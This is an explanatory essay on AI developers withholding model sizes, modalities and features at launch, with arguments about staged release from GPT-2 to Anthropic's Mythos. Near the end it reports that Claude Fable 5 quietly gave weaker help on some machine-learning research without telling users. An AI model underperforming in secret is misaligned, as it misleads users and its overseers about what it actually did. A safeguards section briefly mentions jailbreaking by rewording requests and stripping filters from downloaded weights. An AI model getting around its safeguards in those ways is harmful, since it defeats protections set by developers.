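# Withholding Model Sizes, Modalities and Features When AI Systems Are Launched

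## What developers hold back at launch, and how to measure how long it lasts

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that can take in text, sound, images and video and produce text, sound and images. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), customers could send it only text and images that day and receive only text, and the other inputs and outputs would follow over "the upcoming weeks and months".

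A developer withholds part of an AI system when it has built the whole system but releases only some of it at launch. The withheld part may be the largest size of a model, a kind of input such as photographs, a kind of output such as speech, or one use of an available feature, such as making pictures of real people. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

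Withholding a whole system from the public is a different decision from launching it with parts missing. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Two days later Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to some users, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With a partial launch, people can use the product and see what it lacks, and the announcement gives a start date for measuring how long the missing parts are held back.

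### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A developer can therefore finish a model and still leave some of its abilities out of the system that customers use.

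A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted as the model learns. The weights are the file of learned parameters, and anyone who has that file can run and retrain the model without the developer. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and offer the model as a hosted service, which customers use through a website, an app, or an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model).

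A modality is a kind of input or output a model handles, such as text, images, speech or video. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a rule. Developers usually describe such safeguards in a system card, a report on a system's risks and tests. System cards tend to appear at launch, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024, about twelve weeks after the model was announced.

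### How a developer withholds part of a system

Developers have four technical means of holding something back. They differ in who can undo them, and in whether anyone can.

OpenAI at first published the weights of only the smaller GPT-2 models. A developer using this method trains one design at several sizes, uploads the files for the small models and withholds the largest. Nobody can recover the large model from a small one's file, because the extra parameters are not in it. However, an outside group with enough money and data can train a comparable model without permission. The developer can end the restriction at any time by uploading the withheld model's file.

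A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that code and model sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. This deters casual users, but determined ones find copies stored or posted elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people can also alter a downloaded copy, run it themselves and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Developers don't always control when the weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later.

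In a hosted service, the developer can instead leave an input or output path switched off. ChatGPT's older Voice Mode used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. A developer can withhold speech from a system like this by leaving out the last model. GPT-4o uses a single neural network for every modality, so the same weights produce both text and speech. The restriction is then in the surrounding software, which accepts no recordings from the customer or returns no sound. That software runs on the developer's machines, so only the developer can change it, and it can do so for some accounts before others. For example, OpenAI planned to give GPT-4o's audio and video abilities first to "a small group of trusted partners" among API users.

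Sometimes a developer releases a feature but tries to block certain uses of it by training the model to refuse and adding classifiers. Refusal training comes after the main training and uses example requests paired with the responses the developer wants. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline requests to identify a speaker by voice, while still naming the source of a famous quotation. The refusal rate, which is the share of forbidden test requests that a system declines, rose from 83% in an early version of the model to 98% in the deployed version. The share of permitted requests answered correctly rose from 70% to 83%, so about one in six still failed.

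Alongside this training, developers use classifiers that check each request before it reaches the model, or each output before it reaches the customer, and block anything in a banned category. OpenAI built filters to detect and block music in GPT-4o's speech, and for the first limited trial it also instructed the model not to sing. Developers can change an instruction or a classifier quickly, but changing a refusal the model has learned takes another round of training.

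Users can undo some of these limits themselves. They can jailbreak a model by rewording requests until one gets past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made their systems more robust. Users who have the weights can also delete the filters from the code and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. These limits are therefore much weaker on a downloadable model than on a hosted one.

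Finally, a developer can replace an open-ended choice with a short menu. A speech model that could imitate any voice from a brief recording might offer only a few preset voices, as GPT-4o did, or a picture tool might offer fixed styles and no way to upload a photograph. The underlying ability remains in the model, so the developer may also need training and classifiers to keep the output within the menu. Only the developer can add or remove options, and it can do so at any time.

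Developers can therefore tighten or loosen the limits on a hosted model at any time. They can also update or shut down every copy with little disruption, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests starting with a few selected customers and widening access gradually. The same paper describes how developers who plan to publish weights can offer API access first, and use that period to look for dangerous abilities and train the model further. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes some of these methods. It covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the European Commission tells providers that they can rely on it to comply with the AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, limiting API access to vetted users and not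 offering the parameters for download at first. Under the code, a developer should restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. Developers can do this within hours for a hosted model, but they cannot recall weights they have already published.

### The scale of release

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, placed ways of releasing an AI system on a six-level scale of openness, based on systems made public between 2018 and 2022. A more open release makes the system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control.

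| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes no word that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Sizes or parts in steps, with time between them | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from outside software, sometimes with retraining | GPT-3 at its first release |
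| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | BLOOM |

A system launched with a part held back can belong on more than one line of this table. On its first day, GPT-4o was available for text through a hosted product and an API, but its speech was closed to the public. It makes more sense to place each part separately and track how it moves between lines.

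Staged release means publishing a family of models, or the parts of one system, in steps, with time between the steps to study the effects. Solaiman gives it a separate level because the scale records how a system first came out, and remarks that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 also changed levels, moving from hosted use to an API after seven months. Bengio and colleagues use a newer seven-level scale with no staged level, and treat staging as a precaution developers can take on the way to publishing weights. The newer scale suits partial launches better, because staging describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe the access available at a given point.

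The scale doesn't cover who may use what the developer offers, which Solaiman treats separately as a choice between gated access, where the developer selects the users, and public access. Gating works reasonably well for a hosted service, because the developer can cancel an account, but poorly for downloads, because an approved user can send the file to somebody else. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access builds on the developer's ability to cancel accounts. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer provides abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

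Stages have no standard length. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Three measures of duration

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how long a restriction lasted, all starting from the day the developer announced it. The time to first widening runs until the developer first gives access to more people or allows more uses. The time to general release runs until any ordinary customer can use the part held back. The time to outside equivalent runs until someone else offers a comparable capability to the public.

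The three measures can give very different results, as an invented case shows. On 1 March a company announces an image generator that can also alter photographs, and launches it with photo uploads switched off. On 1 June it turns uploads on for forty architecture firms. On 1 July an unrelated group publishes the weights of a model that alters photographs about as well. The company opens uploads to all its customers on 1 March of the following year. The time to first widening is three months, the time to outside equivalent is four months, and the time to general release is twelve months.

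A critic who thinks the company gave in quickly can cite the three-month figure, while the company can cite twelve months as proof of its patience. Four months is the relevant figure for someone worried about forged photographs, because from July anyone with a suitable computer could make them. For the remaining eight months, the company's rule restricted only its own customers. A small shop that wanted to retouch its product pictures but had nobody to install a downloaded model waited the full year.

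Each measure calls for some judgement. Counting from the announcement gives a firm date but leaves out the time the developer already had the finished system. An "ordinary customer" here is somebody who signs up on the published terms, free or paid, without having to apply for approval. "Comparable" is the hardest word to apply, because a rival's version may be cruder or may need more computing power than most people own. Solaiman notes that consumer hardware is unlikely to run large models. If an equivalent was already on sale at the announcement, the time to outside equivalent is zero, and the restriction never kept the capability from the public.

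Some restrictions never end in a general release. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch page of a video generator, now carries a notice that the Sora product is no longer available as of 26 April 2026. Any limit still in force when a company closes a product ends without being lifted, so the record should give the date up to which the limit held. Averaging such cases with restrictions that developers lifted would obscure the difference between them.

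### Reasons for lifting a restriction

A developer may lift a restriction because its safeguards are ready. If so, we would expect new tests or a new classifier to appear before or with the wider release, and the results to be better than those at the announcement. A developer may also lift a restriction because it saw little harm during limited use. That reason holds only if enough people had access for harm to show up and someone was looking for it.

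A developer may also release a withheld capability because the public can already get it from a rival. Holding it back then prevents less harm and loses the developer more business. The risk that a release adds to what existing technology already poses is usually called marginal risk. Even without a rival, a developer may lift a limit because users complain that it blocks ordinary work. Or the developer may change its principles and decide, for instance, to punish misuse after the fact instead of forbidding a whole category in advance. Such a change should show in its written policies, and probably in several products at about the same time.

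Some delays have little to do with safety. OpenAI said it still had to work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety before it could release GPT-4o's other modalities. A developer that holds back a feature because it lacks servers will release the feature once it has enough of them.

The reason a developer gives for a release should be kept separate from the reason the timing suggests. The developer knows its own motives, but it has an interest in crediting careful testing for a release that a competitor's launch may have forced. The order of events is harder to misrepresent but easier to misinterpret. A company that opens a feature ten days after a rival may have fixed the date months earlier, and two companies drawing on the same published research may solve the same problem at about the same time. Timing is more useful for ruling explanations out. If a rival's product appeared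 after the restriction ended, it cannot have been an available equivalent when the developer made its choice, although the developer may have known it was coming.

Developers provide the best evidence when they state in advance, in terms outsiders can check, what has to happen before they lift a limit. OpenAI named the remaining work in its GPT-4o announcement but set no test for when it would be complete, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether safety, usability or infrastructure was ready last.

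## The case for holding part of a system back

Defenders of partial launches give four main reasons: a delay gives researchers and the public time, use of the weaker version provides evidence about the stronger one, a demonstration warns the people a new ability would put at risk, and caution with weak systems becomes a habit before strong ones arrive. Any one of these would be grounds to withhold something. Most of the reasoning dates from the partial launch of GPT-2, which OpenAI explained at length in 2019. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and records what some of the people behind that decision were thinking.

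### Time to study and adapt

In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the larger model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Three months later it described this as a staged release, meant to leave time for public discussion between releases. A senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron also remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

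Delaying a release does little good unless somebody uses the time. By August 2019 four universities and institutes were studying GPT-2, including the full-size model that the public couldn't download. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell was testing how easily disinformation written by the model deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was measuring its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detection. In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the model's samples, as a propagandist would.

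OpenAI also reported that detection software was right only about 90% to 95% of the time, when it probably needed to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose a social network gets a million posts a day and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 of those, but it also flags 49,500 posts that people wrote. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would wrongly flag only 990.

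The time argument holds only if this kind of research finishes before the delay ends and its results can change what the developer does. OpenAI met the second condition, at least in its stated plans. It intended to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the second-largest model could change that. For the public to adapt, people have to know what they are adapting to and be able to do something about it.

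The argument also depends on what other developers do. Shevlane points out that staged release works only to the extent that it delays the spread of comparable models, so every group able to build one has to hold back too. OpenAI knew from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

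### Evidence from the weaker version

Shevlane describes staged release as a feedback loop in which the lab watches how people use one version to decide how to share the next. OpenAI later made this a general policy. In a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the company argued for deploying less powerful versions of its technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. Starting with weaker versions lets a company make its early mistakes before it releases its strongest one.

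This reasoning assumes that the weaker version resembles the stronger one in the ways that matter. That was plausible for GPT-2, whose four models shared a design and differed mainly in size. It is less plausible when the withheld part is a modality. Watching people type to a chatbot for a year will show how they try to get around its rules, but not whether they would use its speech to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that learning by deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that this would always be true of OpenAI's systems.

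The developer must also be able to detect the misuse. A company that hosts its model can examine the requests people send. OpenAI had published GPT-2's smaller models as files, so it had to look for signs of their use elsewhere. Shevlane reports that by November 2019, OpenAI had found that its fears about machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet come true. This is reassuring only if people who wanted to misuse such a model would have tried to do so with the smaller versions within nine months, and if somebody would have noticed.

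*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to hosted models. It tentatively proposes that developers first launch their most advanced models without fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out long tasks). They would use this narrower release to find and fix problems, or give fuller access only to users they trust or can monitor closely. The post ranks this below most of its other recommendations for AI companies. It also argues that staging matters more when a developer is bad at assessing risks before release and at blocking misuse afterwards. If so, the case for holding a feature back should weaken as the developer's tests and filters improve.

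Evidence is also useless to a developer that won't act on it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports gradual deployment for now, but says in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it works well only for developers who use it partly to decide when to stop.

### Warning without selling

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. A small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023, and the company chose to "preview but not widely release" it. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) urged others to prepare by ending voice-based logins for bank accounts, developing policies to protect people's voices, educating the public about deceptive AI content, and finding better ways to trace where a recording came from. OpenAI argued that people needed to know where the technology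 was heading, "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

Bank logins are an example of how withholding is supposed to work. Some banks let customers into their accounts when they repeat a set phrase, which is secure only while voices are hard to copy. Once a thief can buy a voice-copying tool, a short recording of the customer may be enough to get in. A bank that hears about the tool before it goes on sale can change its login first. A working model is better evidence of the risk than a forecast, and a developer that doesn't sell the model avoids supplying thieves while the bank makes the change.

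However, the warning helps only if banks act on it. Nearly sixteen months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*). He didn't say how many had stopped accepting voiceprints since the announcement, so the warning may have worked on some banks.

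They also have to act before another company offers the same thing. Altman conceded at the conference that OpenAI's decision not to release the technology "does not mean it does not exist". He expected some bad actor to release it because the work was not very difficult.

A public warning can also shorten the time available to respond, because competitors learn that something is possible and may find it more attractive to copy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who set out to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into "a myth" and that he found it "much cooler to do something scary". A warning therefore helps most when the people at risk can respond before others copy the system.

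### Practising caution early

Withholding part of a system can accustom researchers to the practice before it is needed, even if that system isn't dangerous. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it was unsure that withholding was right for that model, but expected that AI researchers would eventually need shared norms about publication. Cameron told Shevlane that progress was speeding up, and that OpenAI wanted to start changing those norms "when it will seem like a big joke", because otherwise researchers wouldn't be ready when it became important. Another member of the policy team acknowledged "some symbolism" in the decision.

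OpenAI also wanted to act first, so that it could propose a more cautious release practice before the ability to generate long, realistic articles was widespread. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing such articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. Cameron and colleagues read this and expected Google to release its work in the usual way.

Leahy's change of mind is the best-documented case of this argument persuading anyone. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers behind the model talked to him for about an hour. Clark described how people might misuse the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

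Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. OpenAI's delay mattered, he said, because developers of far more powerful systems would one day need time to make them safe, and the delay was an early step towards making it normal to give them that time. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, the essay announcing his decision, he wrote that somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He argued that they should be able to postpone a release without being mocked, even if their fears turned out to be wrong.

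Leahy gave up very little by withholding his copy, which was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published, and he later agreed that the gesture was symbolic. One commenter on the essay suspected that he was also swayed by friendly attention from people he admired, but he had also had a friendly hour-long conversation with OpenAI that did not change his decision. The appeal to habit did not reach everyone who could build such a model, and other students published their own version that August.

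The argument from habit depends on developers keeping the custom when a delay hurts them far more than it hurt Leahy, and on their early caution not making later warnings easier to dismiss. Mowshowitz notes that companies that release every model the moment it is ready also set a precedent for others. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the staged release had been "a useful experiment", because the debate showed how many details researchers had to get right. Clark later became more wary of acting on forecasts. In remarks that Willison quotes on his weblog, he wrote that it is hard to know when a risk will arrive, on what scale and how severely, and called this "a big problem" for people who use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

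### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* revisited the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. If that were so, developers could only practise for the jump by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

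Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's present approach, because the company had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that "none of it" had rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. The Decoder summarised his argument as a defence of the decision based on the information then available.

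The records from 2019 mostly support Brundage. By May of that year, OpenAI was describing a gradual release with monitoring between the steps. The fears staff recalled to Shevlane were about fake news and elections. Cameron argued for practising early because progress was fast and getting faster, and that argument doesn't depend on a jump.

OpenAI's account also has some support. The company originally announced that it was not releasing the trained model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. Shevlane observes that this looked at first like a permanent partial release. Staff also admitted that they were acting partly with future systems in mind, so they were deliberately more cautious than GPT-2 alone required. "Outsized" is a fair word for that part of their thinking, even if the explanation about sudden jumps is wrong. The wording of the account was evidently sensitive,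 since the version Mowshowitz quotes calls the caution "disproportionate" and lacks "initially" before "didn't release".

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI didn't define its terms. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI complains that the contrast between "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress leaves unclear what the company expects.

Brundage was more worried about future decisions than about the history. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back. OpenAI wrote in the document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit a model to trusted users or constrained settings if the model's risks became unacceptable. It did not require overwhelming evidence for such a limit, but it also did not indicate how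 much evidence it would need.

A harmless outcome doesn't prove that a delay was a mistake. Suppose a delay costs users the equivalent of $1 million, and immediate release carries a 5% chance of $100 million in harm that the delay would prevent. The delay is the better choice because it prevents an average of $5 million in harm, yet 19 times out of 20 nothing would have gone wrong without it. Mowshowitz makes the same point about GPT-2, whose dangers "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He goes too far when he adds that OpenAI could still have turned the model off, because once OpenAI had published the smaller models' weights, it could only decline to publish the larger ones.

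## The objections: it is futile, it harms defenders and users, and the developer alone decides

Some critics of partial launches want developers to release more, because rivals will soon offer the same ability and honest users go without it in the meantime. Others think the restrictions are too weak, because the company that profits from lifting a limit also decides when to lift it. A few people hold both views. Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind the fake-news generator Grover in 2019, thought researchers needed full access to such models, but he also disliked having made up the rules for sharing his own.

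Critics made many of these arguments again in 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. In that case, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, not just some sizes or features, and gave it to selected organisations.

### Others will soon have the same thing

When OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton asked what this achieved. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), he called the model good, mainstream work, the sort of step he would expect within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong labs. Another researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because of a small improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-2's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was only 0.8 below the previous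 record.

Shevlane traces these small steps to the way academics share credit. The first and last authors of a paper get most of the credit, so few researchers want to spend years on a large joint project. Most publish modest improvements instead, so a breakthrough builds up over many papers and no single paper is an obvious place to stop publishing.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. The model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he reasoned that training it in a month would take 80. Renting ten servers for the month at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, which he doubled to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A government trying to disrupt an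 election could easily afford that, unlike a small organisation hoping to defend against the disruption.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, extends this reasoning to large models in general. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone able to run a large disinformation campaign or wage cyberwarfare could probably build a similar model, so those harms should count for little in a decision about release. They judge that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining harms, which are spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests by people who can use a model but can't build one.

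This argument fits GPT-2 better than it fits a voice-cloning tool or an image generator. A limit on depicting real faces might stop a teenager who wants to forge an embarrassing picture of a classmate, because the teenager would not train a model to do it.

The claim that progress is incremental also needs qualifying, because a small change in method can produce a large change in ability. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI, pointed to a harder test in which a model predicts a word from a long passage. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on that test from 99 to 8.6 (Zelikman, 2019, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*). The joke about 0.8 relied on a test where GPT-2 had gained little. Zelikman still expected somebody to publish an equivalent within a few months. Shevlane later estimated that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for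 about four to seven months, longer than Lipton expected but not long enough to pass many laws.

The same dispute followed the Mythos announcement. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested small, cheap models with public weights on the software flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis. In the discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic objected that Fort had given the models short snippets of code, with hints. Recognising a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Fort replied that these were toy experiments, and that AISLE's full system matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily checked software such as OpenSSL. That is the relevant comparison, though Fort has a commercial interest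 in it.

The blogger dynomight thinks secrecy fails for a different reason. By dynomight's estimate, training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ calculations, which the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2005, at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, could have done in about 41 days. The necessary methods didn't exist yet, but dynomight argues that people had little reason to invent them without knowing how good the result would be. A successful demonstration gives every rival that reason at once, so "the most dangerous thing is the demo" and hiding the details afterwards achieves little. If dynomight is right, a worried developer should keep quiet about what it has built, but the argument gives it no reason to release more.

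### A warning also works as an advertisement

Anima Anandkumar, another machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?* reported that OpenAI had emailed details to selected journalists under embargo, so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. It suggested that an accurate headline would have said OpenAI had improved a text generator. Zellers complained that journalists got a demonstration of the strongest model, while researchers looking for defences at first got only a weaker one.

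Disputes over scientific credit make the suspicion worse. To call a model newly dangerous, a lab has to say that it does something new, which amounts to claiming a discovery. Shevlane found that many academics already thought company labs got too many citations because they marketed their work better. These academics saw OpenAI's warning as another attempt to take credit for the whole field's work.

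Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, made the same charge against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus summed up those nine weeks as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement, and that several people who wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 post, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic.

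Howard answered in 2019 that people ignore a risk until they see it. He and others had long warned about the misuse of language models, with little effect, and the wider community paid attention only after OpenAI showed what its model could do. Zelikman went further and defended the drama, arguing that new laws need public interest. Lipton accepted that both sides could be partly right. The fake articles the model wrote might well have worried OpenAI's staff, and the company also had a history of promoting immature work by playing up its safety aspects.

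Marcus's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Anthropic may have spent the nine weeks building the guardrails it added to the public version, and a valuation can rise because a model is good, not only because it sounds frightening. Even if a developer wants publicity, its restriction may still prevent harm. The lasting damage is to credibility, because people who think they were fooled by one warning will be slower to act on the next.

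### Defenders need the full model

Zellers told Shevlane that with models like these, "the biggest danger is not releasing it". His technical reason was that Grover's weights, which generate fake news articles, can be trained further to detect them. The resulting detector distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and flagged GPT-2's with 96% accuracy although the team had not trained it on any. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) argued that researchers must study the strongest generator available because serious propagandists will use a strong one. The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so propagandists could build something bigger without his help. He also considered letting researchers query the model without downloading it, but thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder the research.

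Howard made the argument more broadly. He saw no practical defence against machine-written disinformation except using the same tools to identify and answer it, and he thought a large community would do this better than a few labs. People who had never used the model would also have little idea of what it could and couldn't do.

However, researchers can have the full model without the public having it. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to four research institutions before releasing it. Zellers at first published only the smaller Grover generators, but shared the largest with more than 30 teams that applied. His case therefore best supports giving many researchers early access. Even then, Grover's accuracy at detecting its own output fell well short of the 99.9% that OpenAI thought detectors would probably need.

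Withholding a model matters more in security, because defenders have to find the flaws in their own code before attackers do. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to those with access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. Every other company had to defend itself without it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) suggests that some can. AISLE combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained on its own expertise, and Fort told Axios that the company finds flaws in well-defended code at a fraction of the usual cost. But Axios also reports that at least one in five cyber incidents the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and companies of that size are less likely to have such expertise in-house.

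If cheap models are good enough for defence, withholding the best one does defenders little harm. But attackers can use cheap models too, so withholding the best one gives little protection. If equivalents are available to everyone, the restriction may be futile, but it doesn't leave defenders helpless. Both objections hold only if attackers can get an equivalent and most defenders can't, which is what Howard feared about GPT-2.

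### Ordinary users lose a tool

Most people who want a withheld feature have harmless plans for it. Nick Cammarata, then a researcher at OpenAI, supported the company's handling of GPT-2 but was sad about the tinkerers who could have built applications or startups on it. Bommasani and colleagues point to languages with little written text, which commercial companies serve badly and outside researchers can sometimes add to a published model. GPT-4's image input was more than a convenience for blind people who used it through the app Be My Eyes.

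Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, thought releasing GPT-2 would also make the public safer. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew they could be altered, whereas everybody has now heard of Photoshop. Zhang wanted people to learn about machine-written text in the same way, by seeing what artists and hobbyists made with published code.

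Zelikman replied that photographs usually support what somebody has said or written, while language is how people tell each other things. He added that awareness doesn't help a reader who faces a thousand comments and can't tell which are real. He described several ways a forum might adapt, each with a drawback. It could verify everyone's identity, which would end anonymity. Its users could trust only people they already knew, which would create echo chambers. Or it could require long posts, which would work only until models learned to write those too.

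Zhang's position was more moderate than his title suggested. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. A date would let users plan and limit how much the delay harmed them. But a developer that had committed to a date would have to break its promise to wait longer if its tests went badly.

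Users are worse off still when they don't know about a limit, because they don't know to look for another tool. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public counterpart to Mythos with safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model gave weaker help with some machine-learning research without notifying the user. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it either refuses such requests or hands them to a weaker model, and notifies the user.

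Some people who depend on open models still see value in restrictions. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls such models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. But he also thinks an imperfect safeguard does some good, just as locking a pistol in a cabinet is better than leaving it on the table. He also thinks it helps to have a company to hold liable when a model breaks into somebody's system.

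### The developer decides alone

Critics who find partial launches too weak first point out that the developer picks the feature to hold back, runs most of the tests, judges the results and announces the release date, all without needing anyone outside the company to agree. The developer also earns money when more customers can use the product.

Outsiders often can't check a developer's claim that a model is dangerous. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic had reported more than 500 serious software flaws found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, before it reported thousands found by Mythos. He wanted to know how much better Mythos was. He could compare benchmark scores, 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but found it hard to say more because Anthropic had kept Mythos private. Outsiders face the same difficulty when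 a developer lifts a limit and says its safeguards have improved.

There is some direct evidence that commercial motives influence release decisions. In October 2022 Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. The quoted passage doesn't mention misuse. It describes a plan, so it can't show why OpenAI lifted any particular restriction, but it does show that OpenAI's chief executive considered openness as a way to hold off competitors.

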